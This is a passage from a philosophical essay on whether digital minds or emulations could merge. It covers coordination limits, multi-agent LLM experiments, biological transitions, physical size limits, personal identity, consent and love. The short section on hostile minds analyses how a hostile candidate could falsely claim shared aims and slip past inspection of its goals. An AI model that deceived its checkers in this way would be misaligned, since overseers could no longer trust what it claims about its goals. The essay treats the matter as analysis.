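But if each part only has to be compared with one fixed template, checking a part takes the same effort however many parts there are, and this calculation gives no limit on the merger's size. For Shulman's operator, the saved emulation is such a template. A mind whose parts all keep learning has no fixed template, because the standard changes as the mind learns. Hanson's limit might therefore restrict merged minds more than the superorganisms he was writing about.

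Contracts can also replace some advantages of merging better than others. Ten minds with a shared project could prevent free-riding by agreeing to pay whoever does the work, as long as somebody could see who had worked. A contract would help the economist and the physicist much less, because neither knows what to ask the other for. Hanson's alternative requires an enforced property system, so it offers little to minds too powerful for any court to control.

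Hanson's doubt about recombining copies concerns technique, so better techniques could remove it. They would also remove much of his objection to running a single version, because that version could learn from all the others. If merging worked well, part of his argument against superorganisms would instead support merged minds.

### Teams that already share a goal

Experiments on teams of AI agents support Hanson's remark that shared aims don't guarantee good coordination. An agent here is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a web search. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team:

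- In an independent team, the agents had no contact, and the system joined their answers together without checking them.
- In a centralised team, a coordinator divided up the work and checked the results.
- In a decentralised team, the agents debated with one another.
- A hybrid team had a coordinator and some direct contact between the other agents.

The experiments covered 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark, using six benchmarks and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Every arrangement had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget, so each member of a team had less computing power to use than an agent working alone.

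The results depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, centralised teams averaged 63 per cent, compared with 35 per cent for single agents, because their members could follow several lines of research at once. In a planning task based on the game *Minecraft*, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the third had anything useful to do. The team then spent much of its budget on messages. Teams also did slightly worse at repairing software, and they generally did worse where a single agent could already do more than 45 per cent of the tasks.

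Kim and colleagues attribute much of this to memory. A single agent has everything it has seen in one place, while a team has to compress what it knows into messages and loses some of it. Merging might avoid this loss, since a mind with one memory and several streams of thought might read in parallel without sending messages. But these agents exchanged only text, so the comparison cannot show whether agents that passed each other their internal states would lose less. Passing internal states also would not have given the two idle agents anything to do.

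Adding agents also has diminishing returns. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that when teams of agents built web applications, the amount of text processed per agent was lowest with about eight agents. In larger teams, coordination work grew faster than the savings from dividing the job. The amount of text processed doesn't measure the quality of the applications, and the best team size by this measure might change if the agents were organised better.

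All of this is only weak evidence about minds with interests of their own. The agents in a team worked for the same goal and had no property to protect, so they had no reason to shirk or betray one another. The experiments measure the overhead of passing information and leave out the conflicts that merging is supposed to end. A real merger would also pool its members' resources, whereas these teams divided a fixed budget. Kim and colleagues' statistical model explains only about 37 per cent of the variation in their results, although it picks the best arrangement for 87 per cent of the combinations they held back to test it. Their strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now at least a year old. If the pattern they found continues, newer models would gain less from working in teams, because a single agent can already do more.

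### When organisms became parts

We can learn more about conflict from biology, because separate organisms have repeatedly become parts of larger ones. In 1995 the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry argued that a few such events, which they called major transitions, explain how life became complex. Simple cells joined to form the complex cells of animals and plants, these cells joined to form bodies, and some insects formed colonies that behave much like single organisms.

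West, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, divide each transition into two steps. Individuals first form a cooperative group, which then becomes a new individual. The second step is complete when the members can reproduce only as part of the whole and have so little conflict that the whole acts as if it had a single purpose.

Many cooperative groups never become a new level of individual, which requires little conflict within the group and members that depend on one another. Some slime moulds meet neither condition, since they live as single cells and gather into a body only when their environment is harsh. Social aphids have little conflict, but they can breed without their helpers. *Melipona* bees depend on one another but have too much conflict. West and colleagues hold that humans also meet neither condition. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry had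 included human societies in their list of transitions, according to *Cancer and intercellular cooperation*. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* (Carmel, Shavit and colleagues, 2023) describes a continuing dispute over whether society is becoming a new level of individual.

People can behave like parts of something larger for a while. Kesebir (2019), in *Psychological and Sociological Pre-Adaptations of Humans to the Transition to Superorganisms*, argues that culture partly fills the role that kinship plays in an ant colony. In one experiment she cites, psychology students conformed 58 per cent of the time to other psychology students and 8 per cent of the time to students of ancient history. She thinks outside threats are the main trigger for such behaviour. For example, George W. Bush's approval rating rose from 51 to 90 per cent in September 2001. A threat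 can apparently produce across a whole nation the loyalty that Hanson found mostly in small groups, but that loyalty fades in times of peace and plenty.

In *Liberté, egalité, fraternité*, the biologist David Queller distinguishes two kinds of transition. A fraternal union joins interchangeable relatives, such as the cells of a body. They gain at first from being a larger group, and kinship limits conflict between them. An egalitarian union joins unlike partners, such as an early cell and the bacterium that became its power supply. They gain because each does what the other can't, and their dependence on each other limits conflict. Copies of one emulation would form a fraternal union, while an economist and a physicist who merged would form an egalitarian one.

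Kinship keeps the peace because relatives carry the same genes. According to Hamilton's rule, evolution favours helping a relative when

rB > C,

where C is the cost to the helper, B is the benefit to the relative and r is how closely they are related. Cells in a newly formed body are clones, so r is 1 and helping pays whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. For full siblings r is usually one half, so the benefit has to be more than twice the cost. West and colleagues find that permanent bodies have evolved only where cells stay together after dividing, so that the whole group descends from one cell. Where cells gather from different places, the groups have remained temporary, even when the cells happen to be closely related.

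Insect colonies begin as families, which leaves more room for conflict. In *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, Bourke (2023) considers a worker whose mother is the queen. On average, she is as closely related to her siblings as to any offspring she might have, so she loses nothing genetically by raising siblings. But if the queen is going to be replaced, the worker does better by becoming the new queen herself, because she would be more closely related to her own offspring than to a sister's. Each of her sisters has the same incentive.

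In some ants, bees and wasps, workers contain such conflicts by stopping one another from reproducing. Large colonies can also have less conflict because each worker has little chance of becoming queen and so has less reason to try. Bourke suggests that less conflict makes a colony more productive, which lets it grow and reduces conflict further. This counts against Hanson's expectation that agreement gets harder with size, at least where disagreement comes from rivalry rather than from members gradually growing apart.

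Unrelated partners need other ways to maintain cooperation. Bean plants give more resources to the root bacteria that cooperate most, and some squid get rid of bacteria that don't glow. Partners can also cooperate because one depends on the other's reproduction. A bacterium that can pass only from a host to the host's offspring spreads by helping the host reproduce.

### Copies and strangers

Copies of one mind would meet several of these conditions. They are as alike as the cells of a new body, and they all descend from one saved state. But likeness alone doesn't give them a common interest. Evolution has shaped cells over a very long time to help others with the same genes. Two copies of a selfish man would each want to survive, and they would fight if the server had room for only one. Selection might eventually change this, since a family of copies that helped one another would outgrow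 a family that didn't. An employer could produce cooperative copies much faster by copying someone who already didn't mind which copy survived.

Copies also fail the test of mutual dependence, because each can do whatever the original could do, and so could leave and function on its own. To prevent this, an engineer could give each copy only some of the skills or memories it needs, much as the cells of an animal specialise until none can live alone.

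Minds of different origin have the advantage of an egalitarian union, since each has something the other lacks. But they have different goals and no kinship, so they would need something like the bean plant's rewards or the bacterium's shared fate to keep them cooperating. Under a treaty like Dai's, digital minds could write a single set of goals for the mind that replaces them. Organisms that merged had no such option, since a bacterium cannot rewrite its genes to suit its host. Digital minds of different origin may therefore be able to unite more easily than the evolutionary record suggests, provided that each can verify what the other contributes.

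Ignorance can also prevent conflict. Bourke describes bee colonies in which the queen has mated with several males. Workers in these colonies would gain by favouring full sisters over half-sisters, but they can't tell them apart, so this conflict doesn't arise. Similarly, if no part of a merged mind could tell whether a goal or memory came from Albert or Bob, no part could favour those that came from one of them.

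A group that starts without conflict can still develop it. Mutations accumulate as the cells of a body divide, and sometimes one line of cells becomes a cancer, multiplying at the expense of the rest. Most cancers die with the body they kill, but this doesn't prevent cancer, because the cells that multiply fastest still take over while the body is alive.

Software copies can be exact, so in a digital mind the changes would come mainly from learning. Suppose each part of a merged mind has one chance in a million per day of coming to value its own copying above everything else. This would happen about once every three years in a mind with a thousand parts, but about a thousand times a day in a mind with a billion. The larger mind would need the equivalent of an immune system running all the time.

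Animals have another defence: each generation starts again from a single cell. *Multicellularity in animals* compares this bottleneck to strict monogamy in the insects that form the most tightly knit colonies, where a queen mates with one male and never mates again. Both align the members' interests at the start. A merged mind that wanted to live indefinitely and remember everything would never get such a fresh start.

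### Shared mistakes and hostile minds

Even a merged mind without internal conflict could be wrong. Suppose eleven separate minds each have a 10 per cent chance of misjudging a question, and their errors are independent. If they vote, the majority will be wrong about 3 times in 10,000. If they merge into a mind as reliable as any one of them, it will be wrong 1 time in 10. A merged mind might well be more reliable than its members were, but to match the vote in this example, it would have to make about 340 times fewer mistakes than each of them did.

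Real minds are never fully independent, and copies of one mind are especially likely to make the same mistake, whether or not they merge. A merged mind could also argue with itself, as the models that Evans and colleagues studied do. This should catch some errors of reasoning, but it is less likely to catch a false memory, because every side would draw on the same memory.

The agent experiments suggest that a separate checker is worth having. Kim and colleagues estimate that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and teams with a coordinator 4.4 times, using a measure based on the extra work that coordination failures cause. Amplification was much lower, about 1.1 to 1.3 times, when measured by the share of tasks that failed, so the larger figures reflect wasted effort more than wrong answers.

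Variety also matters when nobody knows which plan will work. If a hundred minds choose at random among ten plans, only one of which would get them through a disaster, about ten minds will survive it. A single merged mind that chooses one plan at random has a 90 per cent chance of losing everything. It could spread its resources over all ten plans, but only if it has thought of them all and takes them all seriously. A population of separate minds usually includes some that take seriously what the others think is absurd.

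Hostile minds are a more direct danger. A dishonest employee can steal whatever she has access to, but the firm can then dismiss her. After a full merger, the newcomer's memories and goals are part of the mind that would have to remove them. A squid can get rid of bacteria that don't glow only because the bacteria are still separate from it. If one candidate in a hundred were hostile and could pass every check, a mind that merged with a hundred candidates would have a 63 per cent chance of admitting at least one hostile mind.

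The checks would be hard to get right. West and colleagues explain that signals between organisms stay honest when nobody can fake them, when faking them hurts the faker, or when both sides want the same thing. A candidate for merging claims to want the same thing, but a hostile candidate has good reason to claim this too. Inspecting its software would help only if inspectors could reliably read goals from it. Dai's treaty offers some protection, because the parties design the new mind's goals openly instead of simply combining their existing ones. But they would still hand over their memories, which could be false or could change what the new mind wants.

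A mind could reduce the risk by merging only partly. It might keep a newcomer's memories in quarantine, or let the newcomer answer questions without access to anything else. Each precaution reduces the speed and trust that made merging attractive.

A merged mind could also stop admitting strangers. Bourke discusses the biologist Jacobus Boomsma's theory that new kinds of organism arise only from closed groups, which let in no new genes after their founding. Bourke is not convinced that closure had to come first, and thinks it may have evolved during the transition to a new kind of organism. If something similar held for digital minds, the successful ones might merge early, close themselves to outsiders and then grow by copying. They would then be less like bacteria trading genes than Sotala and Valpola expected.

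### Light and heat

The speed of light would limit the size of a merged mind, however loyal its parts were. A human mind acts as a whole on a timescale of a tenth of a second or more, and light travels about 30,000 km in a tenth of a second. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, gives this distance as the largest size a human-like mind could reach at normal speed before delays slowed it down. A faster mind would have to be smaller because its signals would have less time to travel.

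| Speed of thought | Time for a signal to cross | Greatest span | About the size of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 0.1 seconds | 30,000 km | more than twice the width of the Earth |
| 1,000 times faster | 0.1 milliseconds | 30 km | a large city |
| 1,000,000 times faster | 0.1 microseconds | 30 m | a building |

These figures are generous. As Sandberg points out in a later blog post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, the spans halve if one part has to send a question and get an answer back in the same time. Signals in glass fibre also travel at only about two-thirds of the speed of light, so crossing a cable halfway round the world would take the whole tenth of a second available to a mind running at human speed.

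Signal delay would mainly limit unity of experience, at least if one field of consciousness needs its parts to exchange signals about as quickly as the parts of a brain do. Unity of agency can survive much longer delays. Two copies of a mind on different planets could pursue the same goals for years, and would only have to exchange news often enough to keep their plans from clashing.

Sandberg also suggests how a larger mind might stay unified. People react quickly although their brains as a whole are slow, because fast local systems handle most tasks and slower ones regulate them. People then feel that they consciously started actions that began several hundred milliseconds before they were aware of them. A very large mind could have many more such layers, with the highest working extremely slowly but still seeming to itself to act in real time. It is debatable whether this would be one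 mind or many fast minds governed by a slow one, since the lower layers might have thoughts of their own that ended long before the top layer became aware of them.

Wiring takes up a larger share of a mind as the mind grows. Sandberg sketched a computer called Zeus, a ball of diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 km, in which each processor has about a hundred links and only one link in a hundred is long. Even so, the long links fill about 2,200 times as much space as the processors. Doubling the radius of this design gives it eight times as many processors but sixteen times the volume of wiring, because there are eight times as many long links and each is twice as long.

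Heat would probably limit fast minds before the speed of light did. A ball of hardware produces heat throughout its volume but loses it only through its surface. In his later post, Sandberg calculates that if the hardware gave off as much heat per cubic metre as a human brain and cooled only by radiating, it could have a radius of about 2 km before it melted. If heat rises in proportion to speed, the maximum radius would be only 2 m for hardware a thousand times faster and 2 mm for hardware a million times faster. Pumped coolant and more efficient hardware would allow much larger sizes, but the coolant takes up space, which pushes the processors further apart and lengthens the delays.

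A mind could instead choose to run slowly, which would let it grow larger. Sandberg estimates that one efficient kind of hardware could fill a ball with a radius of 470 m at full speed, or 470 km at 3 per cent of full speed. The slower ball would do far more computing in total, though its parts would be less closely synchronised. Competition could favour small, fast minds or large, slow ones, depending on whether the work rewarded quick answers or a large amount of thinking.

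Neither limit sets a fixed number of minds that could merge. A ball 30 m across has room for about ten million human brains, so if engineers could keep it cool, a merged mind of that size could hold the memories of everyone in a large city. But if the parts of a merged mind thought a million times faster than people do, a message sent by cable from the other side of the Earth would seem to them to take more than a day to arrive. At that speed the planet would probably have many separate minds, even if they were all willing to merge.

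## Would the people who merge survive?

Few people would agree to merge if they expected to die in the process. Albert and Bob, the imaginary pair who become Albob, would each want to know whether he was going to wake up afterwards.

Albob can be the same person as at most one of Albert and Bob. The simplest answer, that Albob is both of them, leads to a contradiction. If Albob is the same person as Albert and also the same person as Bob, then Albert and Bob are the same person as each other. But they were two people yesterday, and Bob may have been asleep while Albert was awake. Even if they are very alike, they are still two people, just as identical twins are.

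### Four verdicts

*Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) describes three kinds of theory about what a person needs to survive. On a biological theory, a person survives only if their brain or body does. On a psychological theory, their memories and other mental states must continue in the right way. On a closest-continuer theory, a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them. Chalmers uses these theories to ask whether a person could survive a move into a computer, but they also have different implications for merging.

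Sometimes one person clearly survives. If Albert takes in three of Bob's memories and an operator then shuts Bob down, Albert survives and Bob doesn't. A closest-continuer theorist might extend this to deeper mergers by saying that the merged person, Albob, is whoever contributed more to him. But suppose Albert contributes 40 units of memory and character. He then survives if Bob contributes 39 units but not if Bob contributes 41, even though his own contribution is the same in both cases. Chalmers notes that some people find it unacceptable for survival to depend on outside facts in this way. If both men contribute 40, the theory gives no reason to choose either.

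The philosopher Derek Parfit proposed a test under which neither Albert nor Bob would be the same person as Albob. *Personal Identity* (Parfit, 1971) proposes that an earlier and a later person are the same if they are psychologically continuous and nobody else who lives at the same time as one of them is continuous with the other. Albert fails because Bob lives at the same time and is also continuous with Albob, and Bob fails for the same reason. Parfit allowed that having the same body might sometimes be enough for identity, but that hardly helps Albert and Bob, who are emulations.

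A biological theory can imply that both survive. If surgeons connect two living brains with a cable, both brains are still alive, even if they now share a single mind. But if the two minds move into an exocortex and the brains die, the same theory implies that neither person survives.

Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, suggests another way for both to survive. He held that when a person divides into two, there were two people all along, who shared the early part of their lives. In the reverse case, Albert and Bob would be two people who share the later part, much as two roads can share a stretch of tarmac. This avoids the contradiction because "Albob" is only a name for the part they share. One odd result is that if Albob signs a contract, it isn't clear whether one person has signed it or two. Lewis also reports Parfit's objection that this account misrepresents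 our ordinary desire to survive. Albert presumably hopes for more than to be one of two people who share every thought.

Parfit himself thought the question may have no answer. He compared it to asking whether England was the same nation after 1066. A historian could know everything that happened in the Norman Conquest and still have no answer, without having missed anything. Parfit (1984) called questions about identity "empty" in imaginary cases like these, because he thought a person is not something separate from a brain, a body and a series of experiences. Someone who knew what had happened to all of these would know everything there was to know. If we then decided to call Albob "Albert", we would not have discovered anything more about what happened.

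All of this assumes that Albob is conscious. If he isn't, arguably neither man has survived, however many of their memories he has. Chalmers thinks a good enough emulation would be conscious and leans towards a psychological theory of survival, but he is unsure enough that he would hesitate before letting anyone destroy his brain to upload him.

### What Parfit thought mattered

Parfit's larger claim was that identity isn't what people should care about. He argued for this with an example of division taken from the philosopher David Wiggins. A surgeon puts each half of a man's brain into a new body, and two people wake up with his character and memories. If only one half had survived the operation, most of us would say the man had survived, since people have lived on with half their brain destroyed. When both halves survive, he can't be identical to two different people. But his relation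 to each of them is the same as it would have been if the other had never woken up. Parfit asked, "How could a double success be a failure?" He compared regarding division as death to regarding a drug that doubles your lifespan as death, except that after division the two lifespans run at the same time.

Parfit thought the relation that matters in survival is a combination of psychological connectedness and psychological continuity, which he later called Relation R. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an intention or keeping a trait. Continuity needs only overlapping chains of such links. A woman of eighty may remember almost nothing about being eight, but she remembers being fifty, and at fifty she remembered being twenty. She is continuous with the child she was but only weakly connected to her. Parfit thought connectedness was more important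 than continuity, and it comes in degrees, so Albert could survive to some extent, which is impossible if survival requires identity.

To apply this to merging, Parfit needed a kind of memory that doesn't have to be of one's own life. He called a belief about a past experience a "q-memory" if it seems like a memory, somebody did have the experience, and the belief depends on that experience in the way that memories do. Albob would q-remember Albert's wedding and Bob's wedding equally vividly. For each scene he recalled, he would have to ask whether it had really happened, and then whose it was. Intentions can carry over too. If Albert decided before the merger to call his sister, Albob would wake up meaning to call her.

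Parfit also imagined a very mild merger. He is near the end of a maths exam and can divide his mind at will, so he tries one method with each half and then reunites them. Just before the reunion, he should expect, in each stream of thought, to suddenly remember both calculations. It would be strange to say that anybody dies. But the two streams have been apart for only a few minutes and began with the same character and aims, whereas Albert and Bob have had whole lives in which to become different.

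Some critics think we learn little from such examples. Parfit (1987) discusses an objection from Grant Gillett, who found fusion hard even to imagine. Parfit agreed that our concepts may fail to apply once we imagine away the facts they rely on. But he used the examples to find out what people believe about themselves, and he thought most people have definite convictions about these cases. Those convictions could easily be wrong, but they would still affect who agreed to merge.

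### How much of Albert would be left?

Parfit described a complete fusion in which two people lose consciousness, their bodies grow into one, and one person wakes up. All their memories can survive, but some of their character must be lost. Where their traits are compatible, the new person can have both. If someone who likes Palladio and plans to visit Venice fused with someone who likes Giotto and plans to visit Padua, the new person would like both and intend to make both trips. When traits conflict, those of equal strength cancel out, and if one is stronger, it survives in a weaker form. If one person hates red hair and always votes Labour, and the other loves red hair and always votes Conservative, the new person is indifferent to red hair and might vote either way.

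Parfit admitted that it is less absurd to call fusion death than to call division death, because the person who wakes up isn't wholly like either of the original two. But many people welcome treatments that change their character, and he thought that only "the very self-satisfied" would see such changes as death. He also compared fusion to marriage. People can choose whom to fuse with as carefully as they choose whom to marry, and they have as much control over what the resulting person does as they would over what a couple does. The comparison seems too favorable to fusion, because someone who marries still exists afterward and can leave if they regret it.

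Merging similar people preserves more of each of them than merging opposites. If Albert and Bob are much alike, then out of a hundred of Albert's desires and habits, perhaps 70 match Bob's, 20 are different but compatible, and 10 conflict. Albob, the person they merge into, would then keep 90 of the hundred at full strength. If Bob is close to Albert's opposite, perhaps 20 match, 20 are compatible, and 60 conflict, so Albob would keep only 40 at full strength. Albob has all of Albert's memories in both cases.

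A count like this leaves out how much each item matters. A committed communist who merges with an equally committed anti-communist may lose only one item in a hundred, but he might have been willing to die for that one.

Albert can gain all of a physicist's knowledge without losing any of his own, so differences in knowledge do little to threaten his survival. Differences in aims are much more dangerous. This suggests that the best partner would have different knowledge but the same aims. Minds that merged to end a conflict would risk losing more of themselves than minds that merged to solve a problem, unless they wrote both sets of aims into the new mind, as Wei Dai's treaty would.

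The number of people who merge also matters. If Albert merges with a million others, the resulting mind could still have all his memories, but they would be about a millionth of what it remembers. Parfit's theory counts links between earlier and later selves, so by that measure Albert loses nothing when other people's memories are added to his. But a mind that can attend to only one thing at a time might not think of his childhood for centuries. It seems doubtful that he survives in any sense he would care about if his memories are only stored.

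Repeated mergers would wear people away more reliably. If each merger preserves 90 per cent of the remaining direct links to the original person, about 35 per cent are left after ten mergers and 12 per cent after twenty, even though each merged person is continuous with the one before.

Parfit imagined beings who live like this, fusing every autumn and dividing every spring. Each individual lasts only half a year, so "I" covers too little to be very useful, and they have to talk about past and future selves instead. In time, everyone who lived before a certain date might be an ancestor of everyone who lives after a later one. If the beings fuse in pairs, the number of ancestors each one has from the original population can at most double each time, so a population of a million would need at least twenty rounds. Digital workers who merged and divided every day could reach that point in about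 three weeks. By then, it would make little sense for any of them to ask which original workers had survived.

In *When Two Become One*, Zohny and Savulescu (2024) suggest that a sudden, radical merger could break psychological connectedness even though continuity remains, which would be "a kind of death". They think a gradual merger might allow the original identities to persist. But if both produce the same Albob, with the same memories and aims, Albert is no more closely connected to him after a gradual merger than after a sudden one. The gradual merger does give Albert several years as someone very like himself, and more chances to stop.

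### One body, one life

Parfit explained survival by what a person remembers and wants, but the philosopher Christine Korsgaard starts from the need to act. In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989), she grants for the sake of argument that no deep fact makes someone the same person over time, then asks what makes someone one person at any given moment. She answers that people have to act, and each has only one body to act with.

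Zohny and Savulescu describe a split-brain patient, a boy whose hemispheres gave different answers when researchers asked each of them about his future. The left wanted to be a draftsman and the right a racing driver. But they shared one body, and if each had sent its own orders to his limbs, he would have become neither, so they had to settle on something.

Korsgaard adds that when people make a choice, they think of themselves as something over and above their desires that decides between them, rather than just waiting to see which desire wins. Most of the things they choose, such as a career or a friendship, also take time to pursue, so a person who cares about one now has to identify with whoever will carry it on. In her view, people are each one person because they have one life to lead, rather than the other way around.

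Korsgaard explains the unity of consciousness in the same way, as the ability to coordinate conscious activities. In daily life, split-brain patients coordinate well even without the usual connection between the hemispheres. When the left hemisphere turns the head to look at something, the right one feels the neck move and looks too. The two halves only need to communicate, so she sees no need for a single subject behind them. She says that two people who communicate can likewise become a single agent for a particular activity.

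This part of Korsgaard's argument is less convincing. The copies in a superorganism could coordinate perfectly, but it seems wrong to say they would have a single consciousness just because they worked together smoothly. Korsgaard expects many readers to feel that she has bypassed what is most unsettling in Parfit's arguments. Someone afraid of merging may worry less about whether his plans will continue than about whether he will feel anything afterwards.

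Her argument also applies to groups. Korsgaard distinguishes a nation, a group with a shared history, from a state, which exists because its citizens have adopted a way of making decisions together. States can merge in different ways. When England and Scotland united in 1707, a new parliament replaced both old ones. When East Germany joined West Germany in 1990, it came under the West German constitution. If people are like states, Albert's fate depends on how Albob makes decisions. If Albob decides as Albert always did, but can also draw on Bob's knowledge, then Albert has a good claim to have survived. If Albob decides in a new way that the two men worked out together, it is more natural to say that a new person has replaced them both.

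Korsgaard says that the human body is the basic kind of agent only "as things stand". She accepts that different technology could produce a different basic agent, but thinks this changes nothing important, because people would still have to act. They would, but digital minds might not have to act with one body. If two emulations share a single robot, they have to agree on what it does, and may need to become one person to use it well. An emulation with ten robots has much less need to settle its conflicts. If it wanted to be both a draftsman and a racing driver, it could run a copy for each. So the practical need that makes each human body one person could make ten digital minds into one person, or one mind into ten people.

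Danaher and Petersen note that the philosopher Carol Rovane has long argued that such larger persons are possible. If a group can become one person by coming to act as one, a merger can produce a person without a single brain or field of experience. A sufficiently close partnership might be enough. The number of persons would then depend on how minds organise their work, and better connections between minds could change that number.

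Danaher and Petersen also doubt that the need for unity is as strong as Korsgaard thinks. They point to the philosopher Galen Strawson, who says that he has no strong sense of lasting over time and experiences himself as a series of brief selves. But he has written several essays about this, which takes planning. His case suggests that people can do without feeling like one continuing person, but not that they can do without acting as one.

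Korsgaard's account explains why Albob would be a person, but it doesn't follow that he would be Albert. He would be Albert only if Albert could see Albob's life as the continuation of his own. Suppose Albert's main aim is to bring up his daughter. He has reason to care about Albob's future as his own if Albob still wants to bring her up, but loses that reason if Albob loses interest in her. So Korsgaard, like Parfit, gives Albert a reason to choose a partner who shares his aims.

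### Shared senses and separate selves

A few human cases come partway to a merger. Krista and Tatiana Hogan are conjoined twins whose brains connect at the thalamus, a structure that relays signals from the senses. According to Zohny and Savulescu, each twin can report what the other's eyes see and locate a touch on the other's body. Both react at the same moment when either is hurt, and each can move limbs that the other's brain controls. When Tatiana eats certain foods, Krista feels an aversion to them. The twins also say they can talk to each other internally, though Zohny and Savulescu know of no test of this.

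These observations do not settle whether the twins share one experience of a pain or have two matching ones. Zohny and Savulescu cite the philosopher Tom Cochrane, who argues that the twins do share experiences, based on how particular brain areas process perceptions.

Whichever is right, the twins seem to be two people. Krista still objects to food that Tatiana is willing to eat, and an internal conversation needs two speakers. So people can probably share a good deal of sensation without either disappearing. The twins seem to combine much shared experience with separate agency, which is the combination hardest to find elsewhere. But they have been joined since before birth, and their brains developed together. Because they never had separate lives to lose, their case tells us little about what would happen to two adults who connected their brains at forty, and even less about people who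 shared their memories and goals.

Dissociative identity disorder raises the question of whether several selves can become one. A person with this diagnosis has two or more distinct identities, often called alters, and usually has gaps in memory between them. Some therapists aim for integration, in which the alters give way to one identity that can remember what all of them did.

Whether integration could wrong an alter depends on what alters are. If they are parts of one person, the patient's consent is enough, and losing the divisions between them is no more a death than getting over an inner conflict. If each alter is a person, an alter integrated against its will has the same complaint as a man forced to merge. Korsgaard's argument favours integration, because the alters share one body and can't each lead a full life with it. But that only gives them a reason to cooperate, which they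 might do by taking turns. Integration could preserve all of an alter's memories but only some of its aims, in which case, on Parfit's view, the alter would survive in part.

This case resembles merging much more in its result than in its starting point. The alters developed in one brain, and the divisions between them may cause the patient serious distress. Albert and Bob are two healthy people who could each go on living without merging. So even if integration harms nobody, merging Albert and Bob might.

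### Consent and the way back

Danaher and Petersen think that nobody should join a hivemind unwillingly. Some critics would say that nobody can validly consent to joining one, just as nobody can consent to slavery. Danaher and Petersen reply that consent to slavery is irreversible and leaves the slave with a sense of self but no freedom. If the members of a hivemind keep enough individuality, they should be free to leave. If joining dissolves them completely, it is closer to suicide or voluntary euthanasia, and anyone who thinks that a person can rationally consent to those should accept that a person can consent to merging. In one respect merging is less drastic, because some parts of the person carry on inside the collective.

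The reply works if we can tell which kind of hivemind someone is joining. Zohny and Savulescu describe a danger between the two kinds, in which one mind dominates a merger and "locks out" the other. If Bob is still aware but can no longer affect what Albob says or does, his position is much closer to slavery than to death. He might have consented to losing his separate self but not to this. From outside, it might look just like a successful merger, since Albob would say he was happy and Bob could not object.

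Danaher and Petersen also suggest that merging could be a way to live longer, since companies can outlast their founders. This is hard to reconcile with the comparison to suicide, unless survival comes in degrees. A collective that lasted ten thousand years might keep a founder's memories and aims for the first century and lose almost all of them after that. The founder would gain some extra life, but far less than ten thousand years.

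It is also hard to make an informed choice about something that will change what one values. Albert can judge the merger only by his present values, and Albob may be delighted with things that Albert would have hated. Danaher and Petersen recommend trying moderate forms of merging before doing anything irreversible, and Parfit mentions a "trial fusion". A trial would be most useful if Albert gave his verdict after disconnecting, because during the trial he might share Bob's enthusiasm. Even then, he would know only what a mild merger is like, and a deeper one could be quite different.

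Albert could also leave instructions, such as requiring a separation if Albob abandons certain values. Zohny and Savulescu compare these to the advance directives that patients write in case they lose the ability to decide for themselves. They illustrate a problem with such instructions using the example of a woman with Parkinson's disease who asks that any treatment preserve her personality. A brain implant then makes her more impulsive and gives her new interests. Doctors offer to adjust the implant, which might bring her old personality back, but she refuses because she likes the new one. Albob could refuse to separate for the same reason. If he is a person with a life of his own, carrying out Albert's instructions might mean ending that life.

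Zohny and Savulescu also imagine a merged mind that separates into the two original people for a few hours each week. They use it as a puzzle about whose wishes should count when the originals refuse an antidepressant that the merged mind wants. The arrangement could also be a safeguard, because it would give Albert and Bob a regular chance to withdraw. It would be most reliable if each man came back with his old values, and less reliable if the merged mind's preferences gradually carried over into his time as a separate person.

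The obvious way to reverse a merger of emulations is to restore a saved copy. If Albert saves himself before the merger, an operator could later delete Albob and restart Albert from the save. Parfit's 1984 discussion suggests that this works well only for a short time after the merger. Parfit had taken sleeping pills that made him forget the last half-hour before he fell asleep, and he argued that losing so short a period makes little difference. But he also imagined dying while a replica of him, made forty years earlier, lived on. He judged this better than ordinary death but not nearly as good as ordinary survival. Similarly, Albob would lose only an hour if the operator restored Albert an hour after the merger, but after forty years he would lose forty years of memories, friendships and plans, which to him would be close to death. Reversing the merger therefore becomes harder to justify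 each year, even though it remains just as easy to do.

The operator could instead restart Albert from his saved copy and leave Albob running. That harms neither of them, and it lets Albert merge without much fear of dying, because someone exactly like him will carry on whatever happens to Albob. But the saved copy weakens merging's protection against betrayal, because Albert could come back and want his share of the property. Bob might therefore refuse to merge unless Albert deleted the copy.

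## Do love, morality and a good life need separate persons?

Even if Albert and Bob were sure that they would both survive a merger in every sense they cared about, they would still have to decide whether Albob's life would be better than the two lives it replaced. Danaher and Petersen think it could be. They imagine a collective that spreads through the universe like the Borg, but asks people whether they want to join. They give four reasons for joining, which concern intimacy, achievement, impartiality and meaning.

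Danaher and Petersen don't claim that merging would preserve everything people value, because no way of life does. A devoted parent may give up some success at work, but nobody concludes that parenthood is undesirable. They think it is enough if merging brings some goods and makes up for significant losses. This standard is fair, but applying it requires listing the losses as carefully as the gains.

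In *Should We Use Technology to Merge Minds?*, Danaher and Nyholm (2021) raise the possibility that merging is what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls a transformative experience, which nobody can rationally evaluate before having it. If so, Albert can't know beforehand how much he would enjoy being Albob, but he can still work out whether Albob would have anyone to love.

### Love without a second person

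Friends and lovers try to know each other's inner lives, but never entirely succeed. Danaher and Petersen say that mental barriers remain even during sex, and they think that sharing experience would lower them. In a mild version, a grandmother could watch a baby's first steps through a parent's eyes, or a couple could feel each other's emotions directly. A complete merger would remove the barriers.

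Some philosophers already describe love as a kind of merger. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Love* (2005), Robert Nozick argued in 1989 that to love someone is to want to form a "we" with them, and to want them to want this too. The couple pool their well-being, so that each does badly when the other does. They also pool some of their autonomy, each giving up the right to make certain decisions alone. In Nozick's example, someone finds something interesting to read but leaves it for their partner, who would enjoy it more, because it is enough for the "we" if one of them reads it.

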